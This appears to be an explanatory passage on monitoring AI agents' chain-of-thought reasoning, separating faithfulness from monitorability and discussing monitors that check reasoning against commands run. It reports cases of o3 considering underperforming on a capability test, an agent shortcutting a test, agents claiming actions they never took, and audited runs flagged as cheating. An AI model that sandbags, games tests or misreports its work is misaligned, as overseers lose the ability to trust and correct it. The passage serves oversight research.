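An agent's reasoning is often the most revealing part of a transcript. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a capability test and then answered honestly. The final answer alone would not have shown that o3 had considered this.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026) distinguishes two properties of a model's written reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect bad behavior. Suppose the agent with the leap-year task had written "the test only checks 1900, so I'll exclude that year". A reader could catch the shortcut from this sentence, whether or not it describes what went on in the network.

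Claims about actions are the easiest to check. *A False Average* (2026) gives a language model the agent's reasoning, the exact commands it ran and the outputs it saw, and asks whether the reasoning mentions anything that didn't happen. An agent that claimed to have tested 2100 would fail this check if the commands included no such test. The paper also argues that a monitor with good average accuracy can still do badly on some kinds of runs, depending on the reasoning it reads.

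Claims about motives can't be checked this way. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents suggested that the agents' main motive was to learn how an evaluation was scored, rather than to steal its answers. That may well be right, but commands and outputs alone aren't enough to confirm it.

Reasoning that looks clean is weak evidence that a run was honest. In the *K2-Horizon* audit, the word "Jackpot" appeared in four of the 500 passing runs, and the judge flagged all four as cheating. Searching for that word would have missed the other 20 flagged runs.
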